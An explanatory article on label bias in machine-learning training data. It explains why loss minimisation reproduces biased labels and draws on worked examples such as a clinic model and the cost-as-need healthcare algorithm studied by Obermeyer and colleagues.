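# Label Bias in Training Data and How It Shapes What Models Output

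## What labels are and how they come to be biased

Machine-learning systems that flag illness, rank job applicants or name the objects in a photograph mostly learn from examples to which someone has already attached an answer, called a label. Some labels are wrong, and label bias occurs when the errors lean in one direction for some group of people or some kind of case. In *A Framework for Understanding Unintended Consequences of Machine Learning*, Suresh and Guttag (2019) give the example of conditions whose symptoms include self-reported pain, which doctors more often misdiagnose or fail to diagnose in women. Medical records then show fewer women with these conditions than there are, and a model trained on the records tends to miss the same women.

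### Learning from labelled examples

The method behind such systems is supervised learning. "Supervision", as the textbook *Patterns, predictions, and actions* (2021) explains, means only that labels are available.

A developer who wants a model to tell whether a patient has a certain illness starts by gathering past cases. Each case has inputs (X), the information given to the model, such as age and blood values, and a label: 1 if the file lists the diagnosis, 0 if it does not. The model is a formula with many adjustable numbers that turns inputs into a prediction. With yes-or-no answers, there are four combinations of prediction and label, and a loss function assigns a penalty to each. Training adjusts the numbers until the average penalty over the training cases is about as low as it will go. The developer keeps some cases out of training and later compares the model's predictions with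 the labels on these held-out cases. Common measures are accuracy, the share of predictions that match the labels, and the true positive rate, the share of real positive cases that the model identifies, though in practice "real" usually means "labelled positive".

The illness itself appears nowhere in this procedure. Training compares guesses with entries in a file, and so does the test.

The target (Y) is what the developer wants to predict, here whether the patient is ill. The recorded label (Ỹ) is the value in the dataset, here whether the file lists a diagnosis. "Ground truth" is the usual name for labels that training and testing treat as correct, whether or not they are. *Exploring the interplay of label bias with subgroup size and separability* (2025), a study of mammograms, states that supervised classification rests on the implicit assumption that the supplied labels represent the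 ground truth. Clean labels are those that someone has checked against the target or can reasonably assume to match it.

Suppose a developer wants a model that estimates people's height from full-length photographs, and takes both the photographs and the heights from dating profiles. The target is each person's actual height, but the label is the height they entered on their profile. Jacobs and Wallach (2019), in *Measurement and Fairness*, cite research finding that both men and women overstate their height on dating sites, but men do so more often and by more. Tape measures also produce errors, and Jacobs and Wallach write each reading as the true height plus an error, ĥ = h + ε. If the errors average zero, the mean of many readings approaches h. Errors in the dating profiles average above zero, and the average is higher for men, so collecting more profiles would not remove the bias.

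### Bias, noise, missing examples and unjust facts

Li, De-Arteaga and Saar-Tsechansky (2022), in *More Data Can Lead Us Astray*, put the idea into a formula. Labels are biased with respect to a target if, for some group g,

P(Ỹ = Y | G = g) ≠ P(Ỹ = Y | G ≠ g),

where G is group membership. In words: the recorded label matches the target more often for one group than for everybody else. Their cleanest example is the pulse oximeter, the clip on a fingertip that estimates blood oxygen. It failed to reveal dangerously low oxygen about three times as often in Black patients as in white ones. Target and label are the same quantity here, and only the instrument is at fault.

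The formula is a little too simple, though, because it measures how often labels are wrong but not the direction of the errors. If clerks wrongly record one woman in ten as unqualified and one man in ten as qualified, the labels match the target 90 percent of the time in both groups. The two sides of the formula are then equal, yet every error favours men. In *Towards Fairness under Label Bias in Image Segmentation*, Parikh, Frank and colleagues (2026) recognise that either the prevalence or the direction of the errors may depend on the group or on how people made the labels. They trace such errors to guidelines, labelling tools and the experience of annotators, the people or models that assign labels.

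Random label noise is error that is equally likely in every group and kind of case, such as a typing mistake. If one in ten yes-or-no labels flips at random, a group in which 30 percent of people are ill will appear in the data at 34 percent, and a group in which 80 percent are ill will appear at 74 percent. The gap between the groups shrinks, but the group with the higher rate still has the higher rate in the data, and someone who knows how often labels flip can calculate the true rates.

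*Who Is the Regression About?* (Farahat, 2026) shows how much more bias errors can cause when they lean one way than when they are random. A language model marked which of 35,618 LinkedIn job postings offered remote work, and Farahat used the labels to estimate how much more remote jobs pay. The model hardly ever called an on-site job remote, so the usual check, rereading the postings it had flagged, would have found little wrong. But it missed 55 percent of the remote jobs. It tended to catch short postings that mentioned remote work at the top and to miss long ones that mentioned it once. Long postings are for better-paid jobs, so the misses were related to pay even though nobody involved was prejudiced against well-paid remote work. The estimated pay gap was about 9 percent, against about 15 percent after a blind audit had corrected for the errors. When Farahat kept the number of misses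 the same but picked them at random among comparable postings, about two thirds of the bias went away. The rest remained because any remote job labeled as on-site narrows the pay gap between the two groups.

Underrepresentation means that the training data has too few examples of a group, whether or not their labels are right. Suresh and Guttag distinguish it from label bias with a story about two colleagues. One has a smile detector that misses women's smiles too often, and it improves when she collects more pictures of women. The other has a model that predicts which job candidates are suitable, trained on ratings by human assessors, and it seldom picks women. He collects many more women's files, but the model doesn't improve because the new files carry the same kind of ratings as the old. Underrepresentation also affects ImageNet, a collection of 1.2 million labelled pictures. About 45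 percent of its images come from the United States and 2.1 percent from India, and classifiers trained on it do worse on, for example, pictures of Indian bridegrooms.

A dataset can also be biased because it accurately records an unfair world. The literature mostly calls this historical bias. In 2018, women ran 5 percent of Fortune 500 companies, so an image search for "CEO" that returned 5 percent women would have matched reality. Whether it should match reality depends on what the search is for, and better measurement cannot settle that.

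People disagree about where historical bias ends and label bias begins. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026) classifies Amazon's abandoned hiring tool as historical bias, in which data accurately records an unjust world. The tool had learned from a record of men being hired that the word "women's" on an application predicted rejection. Removing the gendered terms did not fix this, because the tool picked up other inputs from which group membership can be guessed, often called "proxies" (Ceccon, Cornacchia and colleagues, *Underrepresentation, label bias, and proxies*, 2025). If the target was whom Amazon had tended to hire, the classification is correct. But an employer presumably wants to know who would do the job well, and for that target the old decisions were biased labels. Li and colleagues conclude that one can never tell from data alone whether label bias is present,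 because the answer depends on what the labels are supposed to represent.

### Three accurate records

COMPAS, a tool that scores defendants in the American justice system for their risk of reoffending, defines recidivism as a new arrest, for a misdemeanour or a felony, within two years. Even if the police database listed every arrest without a mistake, its entries would be perfect labels only for whether the police arrest someone again. As labels for whether that person commits another crime, they would leave out crimes that led to no arrest and include arrests of people who did nothing. Where police watch one neighbourhood more closely than another, this label bias makes its residents look more criminal than people elsewhere who behaved the same way. In *Prediction-Based Decisions and Fairness*, Mitchell, Potash and colleagues (2018) also consider what would happen if crime itself could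 be measured perfectly. The statistical bias would be gone, but they would still not call the data free from bias, because crime rates reflect social conditions, including what the law defines as a crime. The bias that remains is historical injustice, which relabelling cannot correct.

Insurance claims similarly record spending meticulously, because money depends on them. They are good labels for forecasting next year's bills but poor labels for how much care people need, because cost depends on access to care as well as on health. One widely used American algorithm underrated the needs of Black patients because it used cost as a measure of need.

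The photograph is a harder case. Suppose an annotator in Ohio sees a picture of an Indian kitchen and labels the flat iron pan on the stove "griddle", while the family that owns it calls it a tawa. The label is correct if the target is the object's English name, but wrong if the target is the word people there would use to search for the picture. Labels like this are wrong far more often for Indian kitchens than for kitchens in Ohio. The problem is more acute in old archives. *A Task-Level Bias Taxonomy for Historical Image Retrieval* (Gavali et al., 2026) points to descriptions written under the assumptions of a colonial-era archivist. Like the arrests and the insurance claims, "griddle" is accurate about one thing and becomes an error only when it is used in place of another. A proxy label is a measurable quantity recorded in place of the target.

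### Targets that nobody can observe

Often nobody can record the target directly, because it is what social scientists call a construct, an abstraction such as need, merit or socioeconomic status that one can only infer from things one can observe. Jacobs and Wallach brought this way of thinking into the study of machine learning. They argue that every label for a construct rests on a measurement model, a set of assumptions that links the construct to the observation, and that many of the harms blamed on algorithms come from a mismatch between the construct and the observation.

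Even a simple-looking quantity can depend on such an assumption. Britain's Universal Credit benefit system calculated monthly income by adding up the wages a claimant received in a one-month window. Someone paid £1,000 on 30 March and another £1,000 on 29 April could appear to earn £2,000 a month. The label "monthly income" was then double the true figure, even though both payment amounts were accurate.

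Jacobs and Wallach recommend testing measurements for reliability and validity. A measurement is reliable if repeating it gives the same answer. A model of "teacher effectiveness" built from pupils' test results gave Tim Clifford, an experienced New York teacher, 6 out of 100 one year and 96 the next, which is reason to doubt both scores. A measurement is valid if it captures the construct at all, which is much harder to establish. Measuring twice tends to reveal random noise but may not reveal label bias, since a man who overstates his height by five centimetres will probably do so again next week.

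*On the (im)possibility of fairness* (Friedler, Scheidegger and Venkatasubramanian, 2016) had already given the problem a mathematical form. It distinguishes a construct space, which holds the qualities a decision-maker would like to use, from an observed space, which holds the measurements. In college admissions, grit belongs to the construct space and a score on a grit questionnaire belongs to the observed space. The paper defines structural bias as a mismatch between the two spaces that distorts the distances between groups more than the distances within them. In an extreme case, a test takes 50 points off every member of one group, which leaves the ranking inside each group intact but makes the measured gap between the groups wrong.

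Calculating that distortion requires observing the construct space, which nobody does, so people rely on assumptions. Friedler and colleagues name two: "what you see is what you get", which holds that the measurements are essentially right, and "we're all equal", which holds that the groups do not really differ and an observed gap is a sign of bias. The same scores can fit either assumption. *On the Societal Impact of Machine Learning* (2025) extends the point to historical bias, whose presence in a dataset also depends on one's starting worldview. The problem is worse for merit, which has no independent check, than for an oximeter reading, which a blood test can check, or a job posting, which a careful reader can check.

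Labels become biased in three main ways. First, someone may record the wrong quantity, such as arrests instead of crimes. Second, an earlier decision may determine which cases have an outcome to record. A bank, for example, never learns whether the applicants it refused would have repaid. Mitchell and colleagues discuss this problem as "selective labels". Third, the people, instruments or models doing the recording may make the same errors, so consulting another of the same kind repeats the mistake. A single label can have all three problems. *Measurement as governance in and for responsible AI* (2021) gives the example of recording "employee quality" as past salary. Salary does not directly measure quality, an employer has salary records only for the people it hired, and the managers who set salaries may share a prejudice.

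## Why a model reproduces the labels it is given

Advocates of data mining have argued that it takes human prejudice out of decisions. Barocas and Selbst (2016), in *Big Data's Disparate Impact*, replied that "an algorithm is only as good as the data it works with". For biased labels, the slogan rests on an argument with four premises:

1. The loss, the penalty that training reduces, compares predictions with recorded labels and contains nothing else about the target.
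2. With enough data and a flexible enough model, the predictions with the lowest average loss are P(Ỹ | X), the share of cases with given inputs that carry a positive label. They are not P(Y | X), the share that really are positive.
3. For some inputs those two shares differ, because the labelling errors go along with something the inputs reveal.
4. The learner gets no other information about the target.

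If all four conditions hold, every method that succeeds reaches the same biased answer, though a decision tree and a neural network may need different amounts of data to do so. A model that gives a different answer has a higher loss than it could have had, so it is worse by the developer's own measure.

The premise about the loss is little more than a description of supervised learning, but the one about the best prediction needs a short proof.

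### The prediction with the lowest loss

Take all patients who share the same inputs, and call these inputs their profile. Let r be the share of them with a recorded diagnosis. The model cannot tell these patients apart, so it has to give them all the same number, p. Under squared loss, a patient with a recorded diagnosis costs (1 − p)² and a patient without one costs p². The average is

r(1 − p)² + (1 − r)p² = (p − r)² + r(1 − r).

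The last term does not contain p, so no model can reduce it. The term before it is zero when p = r and positive otherwise. Lecture notes from the University of Washington prove the same result for a whole population by splitting squared loss into the squared distance between the prediction and the average label for the given inputs, plus a variance that no model can remove.

Most neural classifiers instead use log loss, also called cross-entropy. The average loss is −r log p − (1 − r) log(1 − p), and its slope is −r/p + (1 − r)/(1 − p). The slope is negative when p is below r, zero at r and positive above it, so the only minimum is again p = r. *Calibrating conditional risk* (2026) relies on the same property of both losses for any number of classes.

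The true share of ill patients, t, appears in neither formula. Suppose t is 0.60 but r is 0.30. A model that answers 0.60 has an average squared loss of 0.30, while a model that answers 0.30 has a loss of 0.21. Training reduces the loss, so it moves the model away from the true share and toward 0.30. *Classification*, a chapter of an online textbook by Barocas, Hardt and Narayanan, compares the ideal predictor to a lookup table that lists how often the outcome was positive for each combination of inputs. If the labels are biased, the table lists how often the outcome was recorded as positive.

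Unlike a lookup table, a real model may not be flexible enough to reproduce the label rates in its training data. *When Does Optimizing a Proper Loss Yield Calibration?* (2023) points out that the lowest-loss model in a restricted family may still be badly calibrated. For example, among the cases it scores at 0.4, the share with positive labels may not be 40 percent. Logistic regression can have this problem. A crude model may therefore miss the recorded rates as well as the true ones.

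Large neural networks come closer to the ideal. In *Loss Minimization Yields Multicalibration for Large Neural Networks*, Błasiok, Gopalan and colleagues (2023) proved that, for all but a limited number of network sizes, a network that minimises the loss also matches the average label in every sizeable group that a smaller network can pick out. If a network is wrong about such a group, attaching the smaller network as a correction would lower the loss by a definite amount but add some nodes. The lowest achievable loss is at most 1 to begin with and never rises as networks grow, so the extra nodes can lower it substantially at only a limited number of sizes. At every other size, some network without the extra nodes does nearly as well as the corrected one, and therefore has a lower loss than the network that was wrong about the group.

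Błasiok and colleagues treat the match between a network's average prediction and the average label in each group as a fairness property. That holds when the labels are clean, but when they are biased, the same theorem guarantees that the network reproduces the bias, because the average it has to match is the recorded one. The theorem covers only networks that have reached the minimum loss, which a training algorithm may not find. The guarantee may also fail at some network sizes, and the theorem allows about a million of these for groups that a 100-node network can detect and a tolerance of 0.01.

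### Two groups of patients

Suppose patients with a certain profile have a 0.60 probability of being ill, whether they belong to group A or group B. Doctors record every case in A but only half the cases in B, and they never record a healthy patient as ill. A clinic treats everyone whose predicted probability of illness is above 0.5. With 1,000 such patients in each group, the outcome is as follows.

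| | Ill | Recorded as ill | Prediction | Clinic treats |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Group A, if the model sees the group | 600 | 600 | 0.60 | everyone |
| Group B, if the model sees the group | 600 | 300 | 0.30 | nobody |
| Both, if the model does not see the group | 1,200 | 900 | 0.45 | nobody |

More data of the same kind would only make the model estimate the wrong number more precisely. With 100 patients from B, the recorded rate will typically be within about 5 percentage points of 0.30, and with 10,000 it will typically be within about half a point.

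Removing the group from the inputs makes matters worse here. The 600 ill patients in B still go without treatment, and now so do the 600 in A. The result depends on the mix of patients. If B makes up a share w of them, the model learns 0.60 − 0.30w, which drops below 0.5 once B is more than a third of the total. If B is only a quarter, the prediction is 0.525 and the clinic treats everyone. A small group can therefore benefit when the model doesn't use group membership, because the larger group's accurate labels outweigh its own.

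In practice, it is hard to hide group membership from a model, as Amazon's hiring tool showed. *Classification* adds that inputs each only slightly related to group membership, such as single website visits, can together reveal it. In the clinic, even one feature that roughly indicates the group would be enough. Suppose four fifths of the patients from the north of the city belong to A, and four fifths of those from the south belong to B. A model that sees only the address learns 0.54 for the north and 0.36 for the south. The clinic then treats patients from the north but not those from the south, so the few members of A who live in the south also go untreated.

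### Two worlds with the same records

Even a cleverer method could not detect the problem with B's labels from inputs and labels alone. Perhaps 30 percent of B's patients with this profile are ill and doctors record all of them, or perhaps 60 percent are ill and doctors miss half. Any given dataset is equally probable in both cases, so no amount of data can favour one over the other. The same is true of cases in between, such as 40 percent being ill and doctors missing a quarter of them. The clinic should treat these patients if 60 percent are ill but not if 30 percent are, and it cannot tell from the data which is true.

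Group A's rate of 0.60 is a clue only to someone who already believes that the two groups are equally ill, an assumption that Friedler and colleagues call "we're all equal". That belief may well be right, but it does not come from the data.

*ProbLog4Fairness* (Adriaensen, Van Praet and colleagues, 2025) describes a system for training on biased data that faces this obstacle. A developer writes a small program describing how the bias arose, for instance that a lender turns down 10 percent of the people in poor neighbourhoods who could repay. The system then trains a neural network to predict who can repay, using the program to relate repayment to the lender's recorded decisions. Somebody has to supply the 10 percent figure, either from knowledge of the lender or from a small sample that records both who could repay and what the lender decided. If the network has to learn the figure too, the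 best classifier "becomes unidentifiable", meaning that several combinations of figure and classifier fit the records equally well, and some of those classifiers are biased. The paper leaves out that case.

*Label Noise* (Zhu, Gangrade and colleagues, 2024) derives a limit on how well any method can learn from recorded labels alone. Let ε be the share of cases for which the recorded labels favour the wrong answer, or favour the right one only very faintly. In the worst case, any such method makes extra errors on at least ε(K − 1)/K of cases, where K is the number of classes, however much data it has. Ordinary training, which ignores the problem, makes extra errors on at most ε of cases, plus an amount that shrinks as data grows. With two classes, therefore, no method can guarantee to reduce the ε term by more than half, and even halving it would require knowing which labels to distrust and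 guessing at random in those cases.

### When nobody knows the error rates

The clinic example has only one profile, but even the pattern across many profiles almost never reveals the error rates, as Bakshi and Maity (2023) found in *Bayes Classifier Cannot Be Learned from Noisy Responses with Unknown Noise Rates*. Their assumptions make the learner's task easier. The chance of a labelling error depends only on the true class, not on the inputs, and errors are not so frequent that the labels become useless. The learner also knows what share of the population truly belongs to each class, so only the error rates are unknown. They prove that all error rates compatible with the data lead to the same best classifier if and only if there are two classes and each makes up exactly half the population.

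The case of two classes takes a few lines of algebra. Let m be the share of ill people whom doctors miss, and a the share of healthy people whom they wrongly record as ill. For any profile,

r = (1 − m)t + a(1 − t).

The best classifier picks out the profiles with t above ½, which are the ones with r above (1 − m + a)/2. The learner knows neither m nor a, but does know the share of the whole population that is truly ill, π, and the share recorded as ill, ρ. These obey the same equation, ρ = (1 − m)π + a(1 − π). Using it to eliminate m turns the cut-off for r into

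[ρ + a(2π − 1)] / 2π.

When π is ½, the term with a disappears and the cut-off is ρ. The learner should then classify everyone with an above-average recorded rate as ill, whatever the error rates are. For any other π, the right cut-off depends on a, which the learner does not know.

Suppose 40 percent of a population is ill but the records show 30 percent. Doctors might miss a quarter of the ill and never record a healthy person as ill, in which case the cut-off for predicting illness should be a recorded rate of 0.375. Or they might miss 40 percent of the ill and wrongly record 10 percent of the healthy as ill, in which case the cut-off should be 0.35. A patient whose profile has a recorded rate of 0.36 is ill with probability 0.48 in the first case and 0.52 in the second. Both explanations fit the data perfectly as long as every profile has a recorded rate between 0.1 and 0.6.

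With three or more classes, the best classifier is never unique. For equally common classes, Bakshi and Maity prove this by showing that if one table of error rates fits the records, so does the table in which each of three classes takes the role of the next, and the last takes the role of the first. This proof would fail if most labels in every class had to be correct, so this part of the theorem may matter less in practice than the result for two unequally common classes.

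Bakshi and Maity also simulated the two-class case. When both classes were equally common, a method that reweights the recorded labels did as well as a model trained on the true labels, given 2,500 examples. When one class made up 35 percent of the population, a gap between the two remained even with large samples. A developer cannot tell from the records alone which case applies, because checking whether the classes are equally common requires true labels.

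In the clinic, the error rate also depends on the group, which the theorem does not allow for. Zhu, Liu and Liu (2020), in *A Second-Order Approach to Learning with Instance-Dependent Label Noise*, studied how such variation affects peer loss, a training method that does not require knowing the error rates. Peer loss takes the ordinary loss and subtracts the loss from pairing one random case's prediction with another random case's label. Their upper bound on the share of wrong predictions rises as the error rates vary more between inputs and as the classes become less equally common. If doctors miss no cases in one half of the population and half the cases in the other, the bound is two thirds even when the classes are equally common. It therefore guarantees nothing better than random guessing, which would be wrong half the time.

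To avoid reproducing biased labels, the learner needs knowledge from outside the records. A common assumption is that there are anchor points, which *Are Anchor Points Really Indispensable in Label-Noise Learning?* (2019) defines as inputs whose true class is certain or nearly so. If everyone in B with some very severe profile is ill, and the records list only half of them as ill, then doctors miss half of these cases, and dividing the recorded rate of 0.30 by 0.5 gives the true rate of 0.60. This calculation also assumes that doctors miss severe cases as often as mild ones, which is doubtful.

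The usual way to find anchor points is to take the inputs with the highest recorded rate. *Provably End-to-end Label-Noise Learning without Anchor Points* (2021) warns that this gives wrong error rates when the data contains no real anchor point. If only 80 percent of people with B's most severe profile are ill, their recorded rate is 0.40. The method treats 0.40 as the share of cases that doctors record, so it converts a recorded rate of 0.30 into an estimated true rate of 0.75. Even the test in *Hypothesis Testing for Class-Conditional Label Noise* (2021), which checks only whether the labels contain errors, requires cases whose true probability is known in advance to be about one half.

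### When random errors do no harm

Many labelling errors leave a model's decisions unchanged. Suppose typing mistakes flip 20 percent of the labels at random. The recorded rate for the clinic's profile falls from 0.60 to 0.8 × 0.60 + 0.2 × 0.40 = 0.56, which is still above 0.5, so the clinic treats the same people as before.

Menon, van Rooyen and Natarajan (2016), in *Learning from Binary Labels with Instance-Dependent Corruption*, worked out how far this extends. Let f be the probability that a label flips for a given profile, and suppose it is the same for ill and healthy people with that profile. Then

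r − ½ = (1 − 2f)(t − ½).

If f is below ½ for every profile, r is always on the same side of ½ as t, so the best classifier for the recorded labels is also the best classifier for the target. This holds even if the flip rate differs between profiles or groups. If clerks flip 40 percent of B's labels and none of A's, B's recorded rate is 0.52, so the clinic still treats B. These labels are biased under the formula of Li and colleagues because they match the target less often in B than in A, but they don't change any decisions. If doctors instead miss half of B's cases, only 30 percent of B's labels are wrong, but the clinic treats no one in B.

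Missed diagnoses do more damage because they push r in one direction only. When doctors never record a false illness, r = (1 − m)t, which exceeds ½ only if t exceeds 1/(2(1 − m)). If doctors miss one case in ten, this threshold rises from 0.50 to about 0.56, and only borderline patients lose treatment. For patients at 0.60, the decision changes once doctors miss more than one case in six. If doctors miss half of cases, the threshold reaches 1, and the clinic will not treat anyone in B, however likely they are to be ill. Parikh and colleagues report a similar contrast in image segmentation, where models outline objects or organs. They found that models tolerate random noise but are sensitive to bias even at modest scales.

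Zhu, Gangrade and colleagues proved that even mildly lopsided errors cannot be harmless in every population. Decisions are guaranteed to be right whatever the true rates are only if the errors are symmetric, meaning that for given inputs, every class has the same chance of a correct label and every wrong label is equally likely. If the errors favour one class, there will be some population where the true rates are close enough to even that the errors change the decision.

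When the inputs leave no doubt about the true class, however, a model can learn it as long as the correct label is more common than any single wrong one. With ten classes and errors spread evenly among them, almost 90 percent of the labels can be wrong. Zhu, Gangrade and colleagues trained a small network on pictures of handwritten digits with randomly flipped labels, and its accuracy stayed high until about that point and then collapsed. Human errors are less evenly spread, but they can be nearly as harmless. CIFAR-10N is a collection of small photographs in ten classes, and in its worst set of human labels 40 percent are wrong. Zhu, Gangrade and colleagues estimate that the label a picture is most likely to receive is wrong for at most about 4 percent of the pictures. They trained a simple classifier on these labels, using image features from a network trained without labels, and it classified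 95.7 percent of the test pictures correctly.

The case that biased labels produce biased output is therefore strongest in areas such as medicine and lending, where people with identical inputs have different outcomes and the true rate is often near the cut-off. A model learns to mislabel an object in clear photographs only if most of that object's labels are wrong, which can happen when nearly all annotators share a habit, such as calling a tawa a griddle.

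Even symmetric errors are harmless only under certain conditions. One is a cut-off of ½, which, as *Classification* explains, is right only when a false alarm is as bad as a miss. A clinic that considers missed illness worse might treat everyone whose predicted probability is above 0.2. Suppose clerks flip 20 percent of B's labels and none of A's, and consider patients whose true probability of illness is 0.10. In A the model predicts 0.10 and the clinic does not treat them, but in B it predicts 0.26 and the clinic treats them unnecessarily. Menon and colleagues show that correcting the cut-off would require knowing the flip rate for each profile.

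Rankings can also be wrong, which matters when a clinic has fewer places than patients. Someone with a true probability of 0.70 and a label flip rate of 40 percent gets a score of 0.54, which ranks below someone at 0.60 whose label is never wrong. The ranking stays correct if, roughly, errors become more frequent as cases become harder to judge, which is a plausible pattern for human annotators.

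Random errors also make learning slower. In the clinic, flipping 20 percent of labels reduces the distance to the cut-off from 0.10 to 0.06. Under the bound of Zhu, Gangrade and colleagues, the same guarantee then requires about 2.8 times as many examples. Menon and colleagues tested a related case on handwritten sixes and sevens, flipping labels more often for digits that were hard to tell apart. A simple linear method still predicted 94 percent of clean test labels correctly when 30 percent of the training labels were flipped, but 69 percent when 45 percent were flipped.

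### Which premises can fail

Developers can add a penalty to the loss for unequal predictions between groups or, if they know the error rates in the labels, a formula that corrects for them. Both methods rely on information or assumptions from outside the labels, and the result is only as good as that input. For example, a penalty that forces equal predictions for A and B helps if the groups are equally ill but does harm if they are not.

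In practice, data and flexibility are limited. A model too simple to treat the groups separately will give B a number between 0.30 and 0.60, which happens to be closer to the truth. Very large networks can instead memorise individual wrong labels. When Zhu, Gangrade and colleagues trained a deep network from scratch on increasingly noisy labels, its accuracy fell steadily, while that of a simple classifier on ready-made features hardly changed. These failures move a model away from P(Ỹ | X), but not generally towards P(Y | X).

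The recorded rate may also match the true rate even when many labels are wrong. If doctors miss 60 of 600 ill patients and wrongly record 60 of 400 healthy patients as ill, the recorded rate is still 0.60. But this protects a model only if the errors cancel for every profile, and there is seldom reason to expect that.

The premise that modern practice most often breaks is that the learner has no other information. A developer who adapts a language model or a vision-language model starts with a model already trained on a vast amount of other material. That model may associate certain blood values with an illness before it is trained on any of the clinic's labels, and such models are sometimes more accurate than the source of their labels. The two-worlds argument does not rule this out, since it covers only what a learner can extract from the inputs and labels it has. But the argument also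 applies to the other material. If the medical texts in it rest on the same incomplete records, they will also support 0.30.

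## When the recorded label measures something else

The clinic's labels were wrong because doctors left some diagnoses out of the records. A proxy label, which records a substitute for the target, can do the same damage even when every entry is correct. Developers often use one because the target is expensive or impossible to record and the substitute is already in a database.

### When a proxy does harm

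Most differences between a proxy and its target are harmless. Suppose a hospital wants to find its sickest patients and ranks people by what their care will cost next year. If each chronic illness adds $2,000 to anyone's costs, ranking by cost is the same as ranking by number of illnesses, and a $6,000 cut-off selects everyone with three or more. But suppose each illness adds $2,000 in group A and only $1,500 in group B, because people in B get less care. Under the same cut-off, people in A qualify with three illnesses, while people in B need four.

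Mhasawade, D'Amour and Pfohl (2024), in *A Causal Perspective On Label Bias*, turn this into a definition. Let s be the best possible prediction of the proxy from the inputs and the group, s = E[Ỹ | X, G], where E stands for the average. The proxy is biased if, for some value of s,

E[Y | s, G = A] ≠ E[Y | s, G = B].

Among people with the same predicted cost, one group is sicker on average. Li and colleagues' formula, which measures how often the label matches the target, does not apply here because the label is an amount in dollars and the target is a number of illnesses.

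Because the definition assumes a perfect model of the proxy, any gap it finds comes from the label, not from poor modelling. A developer who wants accurate predictions for both groups may train a separate model for each, but Mhasawade and colleagues point out that this can itself introduce unfairness when the proxy is biased. In the example, a single model that sees only the number of illnesses predicts the same cost for a member of A and a member of B who each have three illnesses. Separate models predict $6,000 and $4,500, which improves the cost forecasts but worsens the selection of sick patients.

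Mhasawade and colleagues also give a simpler test based on cause and effect. When illness causes spending, spending passes if it doesn't depend on group among people who are equally ill. They warn that passing doesn't guarantee that the proxy is safe. Suppose costs rise with the square of the number of illnesses in both groups. If everyone in A has three illnesses, A costs 9 units per person. If half of B has one illness and half has five, B costs 13 units per person, although the average number of illnesses is three in both groups. A model that can't tell B's members apart will rank them all above A's.

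### Spending as a label for illness

The best-known biased proxy is in a commercial algorithm that American health systems used to choose patients for care management programmes, which give people with complex illnesses dedicated nurses and extra appointments. By industry estimates, tools of this kind score about 200 million people a year. For *Dissecting racial bias in an algorithm*, Obermeyer, Powers and colleagues (2019) had access to the algorithm's inputs and scores, the label it was trained to predict and data on the patients' later health, a combination outside researchers rarely get.

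The algorithm predicted each patient's total medical costs for the following year from a year of insurance claims, using age, sex, diagnoses, procedures, drugs and costs, but not race. At the hospital in the study, patients at or above the 97th percentile of the score qualified for the programme automatically. For patients above the 55th percentile, the hospital asked their doctors to consider enrolling them.

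Obermeyer and colleagues compared the scores with illness instead of cost by counting active chronic conditions in the medical records of 6,079 Black and 43,539 white patients. At the 97th percentile of the score, Black patients had 4.8 conditions on average and white patients had 3.8. Such a count misses undiagnosed conditions, but blood pressure and laboratory values do not depend on a diagnosis. These also showed that Black patients were sicker at the same score, with higher blood pressure, more severe diabetes, and worse kidney failure and anaemia. The difference in blood sugar alone would be associated with a 30 percent difference in mortality.

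The algorithm predicted costs about equally well for Black and white patients. Among patients in the top 5 percent of scores, Black patients later cost $35,541 on average and white patients $34,059. The problem was that Black patients cost less than equally sick white patients: $1,801 less a year with the same number of chronic illnesses, and $1,144 less with the same specific illnesses. Black patients had less inpatient surgery and specialist care, but more emergency visits and dialysis.

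Black patients in the sample had 58 percent more chronic illnesses than white patients but cost only 12 percent more, $8,442 a year against $7,540. This would have been hard to notice from total costs alone, because Black patients' costs were higher.

Everyone in the study had insurance, so a lack of coverage cannot be the explanation. Obermeyer and colleagues offer two other explanations from earlier research. Poor patients find it harder to use the care their insurance covers, because of distance, transport, work or child care. Race may also matter directly, through discrimination or distrust. In one trial that randomly assigned Black patients to a Black or a white doctor, those with a Black doctor took up more of the preventive care they were offered.

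### What a different label changed

Obermeyer and colleagues estimated the size of the harm in two ways and got very different results. First, they simulated an exchange of patients around the cut-off for automatic enrolment, replacing healthier white patients just above it with sicker Black patients just below it until the patients on either side were equally ill. This raised the Black share of those enrolled automatically from 17.7 to 46.5 percent. The simulation used the illnesses patients turned out to have, which a model would have to predict, so the 46.5 percent figure is not the result of a model.

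The second was an experiment in which Obermeyer and colleagues trained three new models on the hospital's own data, again without race, and changed only the label. The three labels were total costs, avoidable costs (those from emergency visits and hospital stays), and the number of chronic conditions that flared up during the year. The table describes the patients each model placed at or above the 97th percentile.

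| Label | Black share of these patients | Their share of everyone's total costs | Their share of avoidable costs | Their share of active chronic conditions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Total costs | 14.1% | 16.5% | 18.7% | 10.5% |
| Avoidable costs | 21.0% | 14.2% | 21.5% | 13.0% |
| Chronic conditions | 26.7% | 12.1% | 18.2% | 14.8% |

The Black share nearly doubled between the first row and the last. A developer looking at overall performance might still have thought the choice of label unimportant, because each model did best on its own label and reasonably well on the other two.

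It still fell far short of 46.5 percent, partly because predicting illness is harder than looking it up. Another reason may be that the inputs share the old label's weakness, since a patient who seldom sees a doctor leaves few claims to predict from. The count of chronic conditions is a better proxy for need than the old label, but it may also miss illnesses that no doctor has diagnosed.

Doctors had the final say on whether many of the patients entered the programme, but they corrected little of the bias. Black patients made up 19.2 percent of those who entered. Choosing at random among people with similar scores would have made it 18.3 percent, and the difference could easily be chance. Choosing the patients with the most predicted illnesses at each score would have raised the figure to 26.9 percent.

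The manufacturer then repeated the analysis on its own data from 3.7 million patients. At equal scores, Black patients had 48,772 more active chronic conditions in total than white patients. Working with Obermeyer and colleagues, the manufacturer tried a new label that combined health with cost, keeping the sample, inputs and training procedure the same. The excess fell 84 percent, to 7,758. This test somewhat favors the new label, because it measured bias in terms of health, which was now part of the label. Still, the drop is direct evidence that the original label had caused the bias, since almost nothing else changed.

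### Whether only the use was wrong

One can object that nothing was wrong with the label. The claims data recorded spending correctly, and the model forecast it well for both groups. Cost was also a normal thing to predict. The Society of Actuaries compared ten of the most widely used algorithms by how well they predicted it, and care programmes are partly meant to save money. On this view, the hospitals misused a good forecast, and "label bias" is the wrong name for their mistake.

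The algorithm's stated purpose was to identify complex health needs, but its developers used cost as a stand-in for need. The mistake was therefore in the design, before any hospital used a score. An insurer could have used the same scores to plan next year's budget with little or no racial bias.

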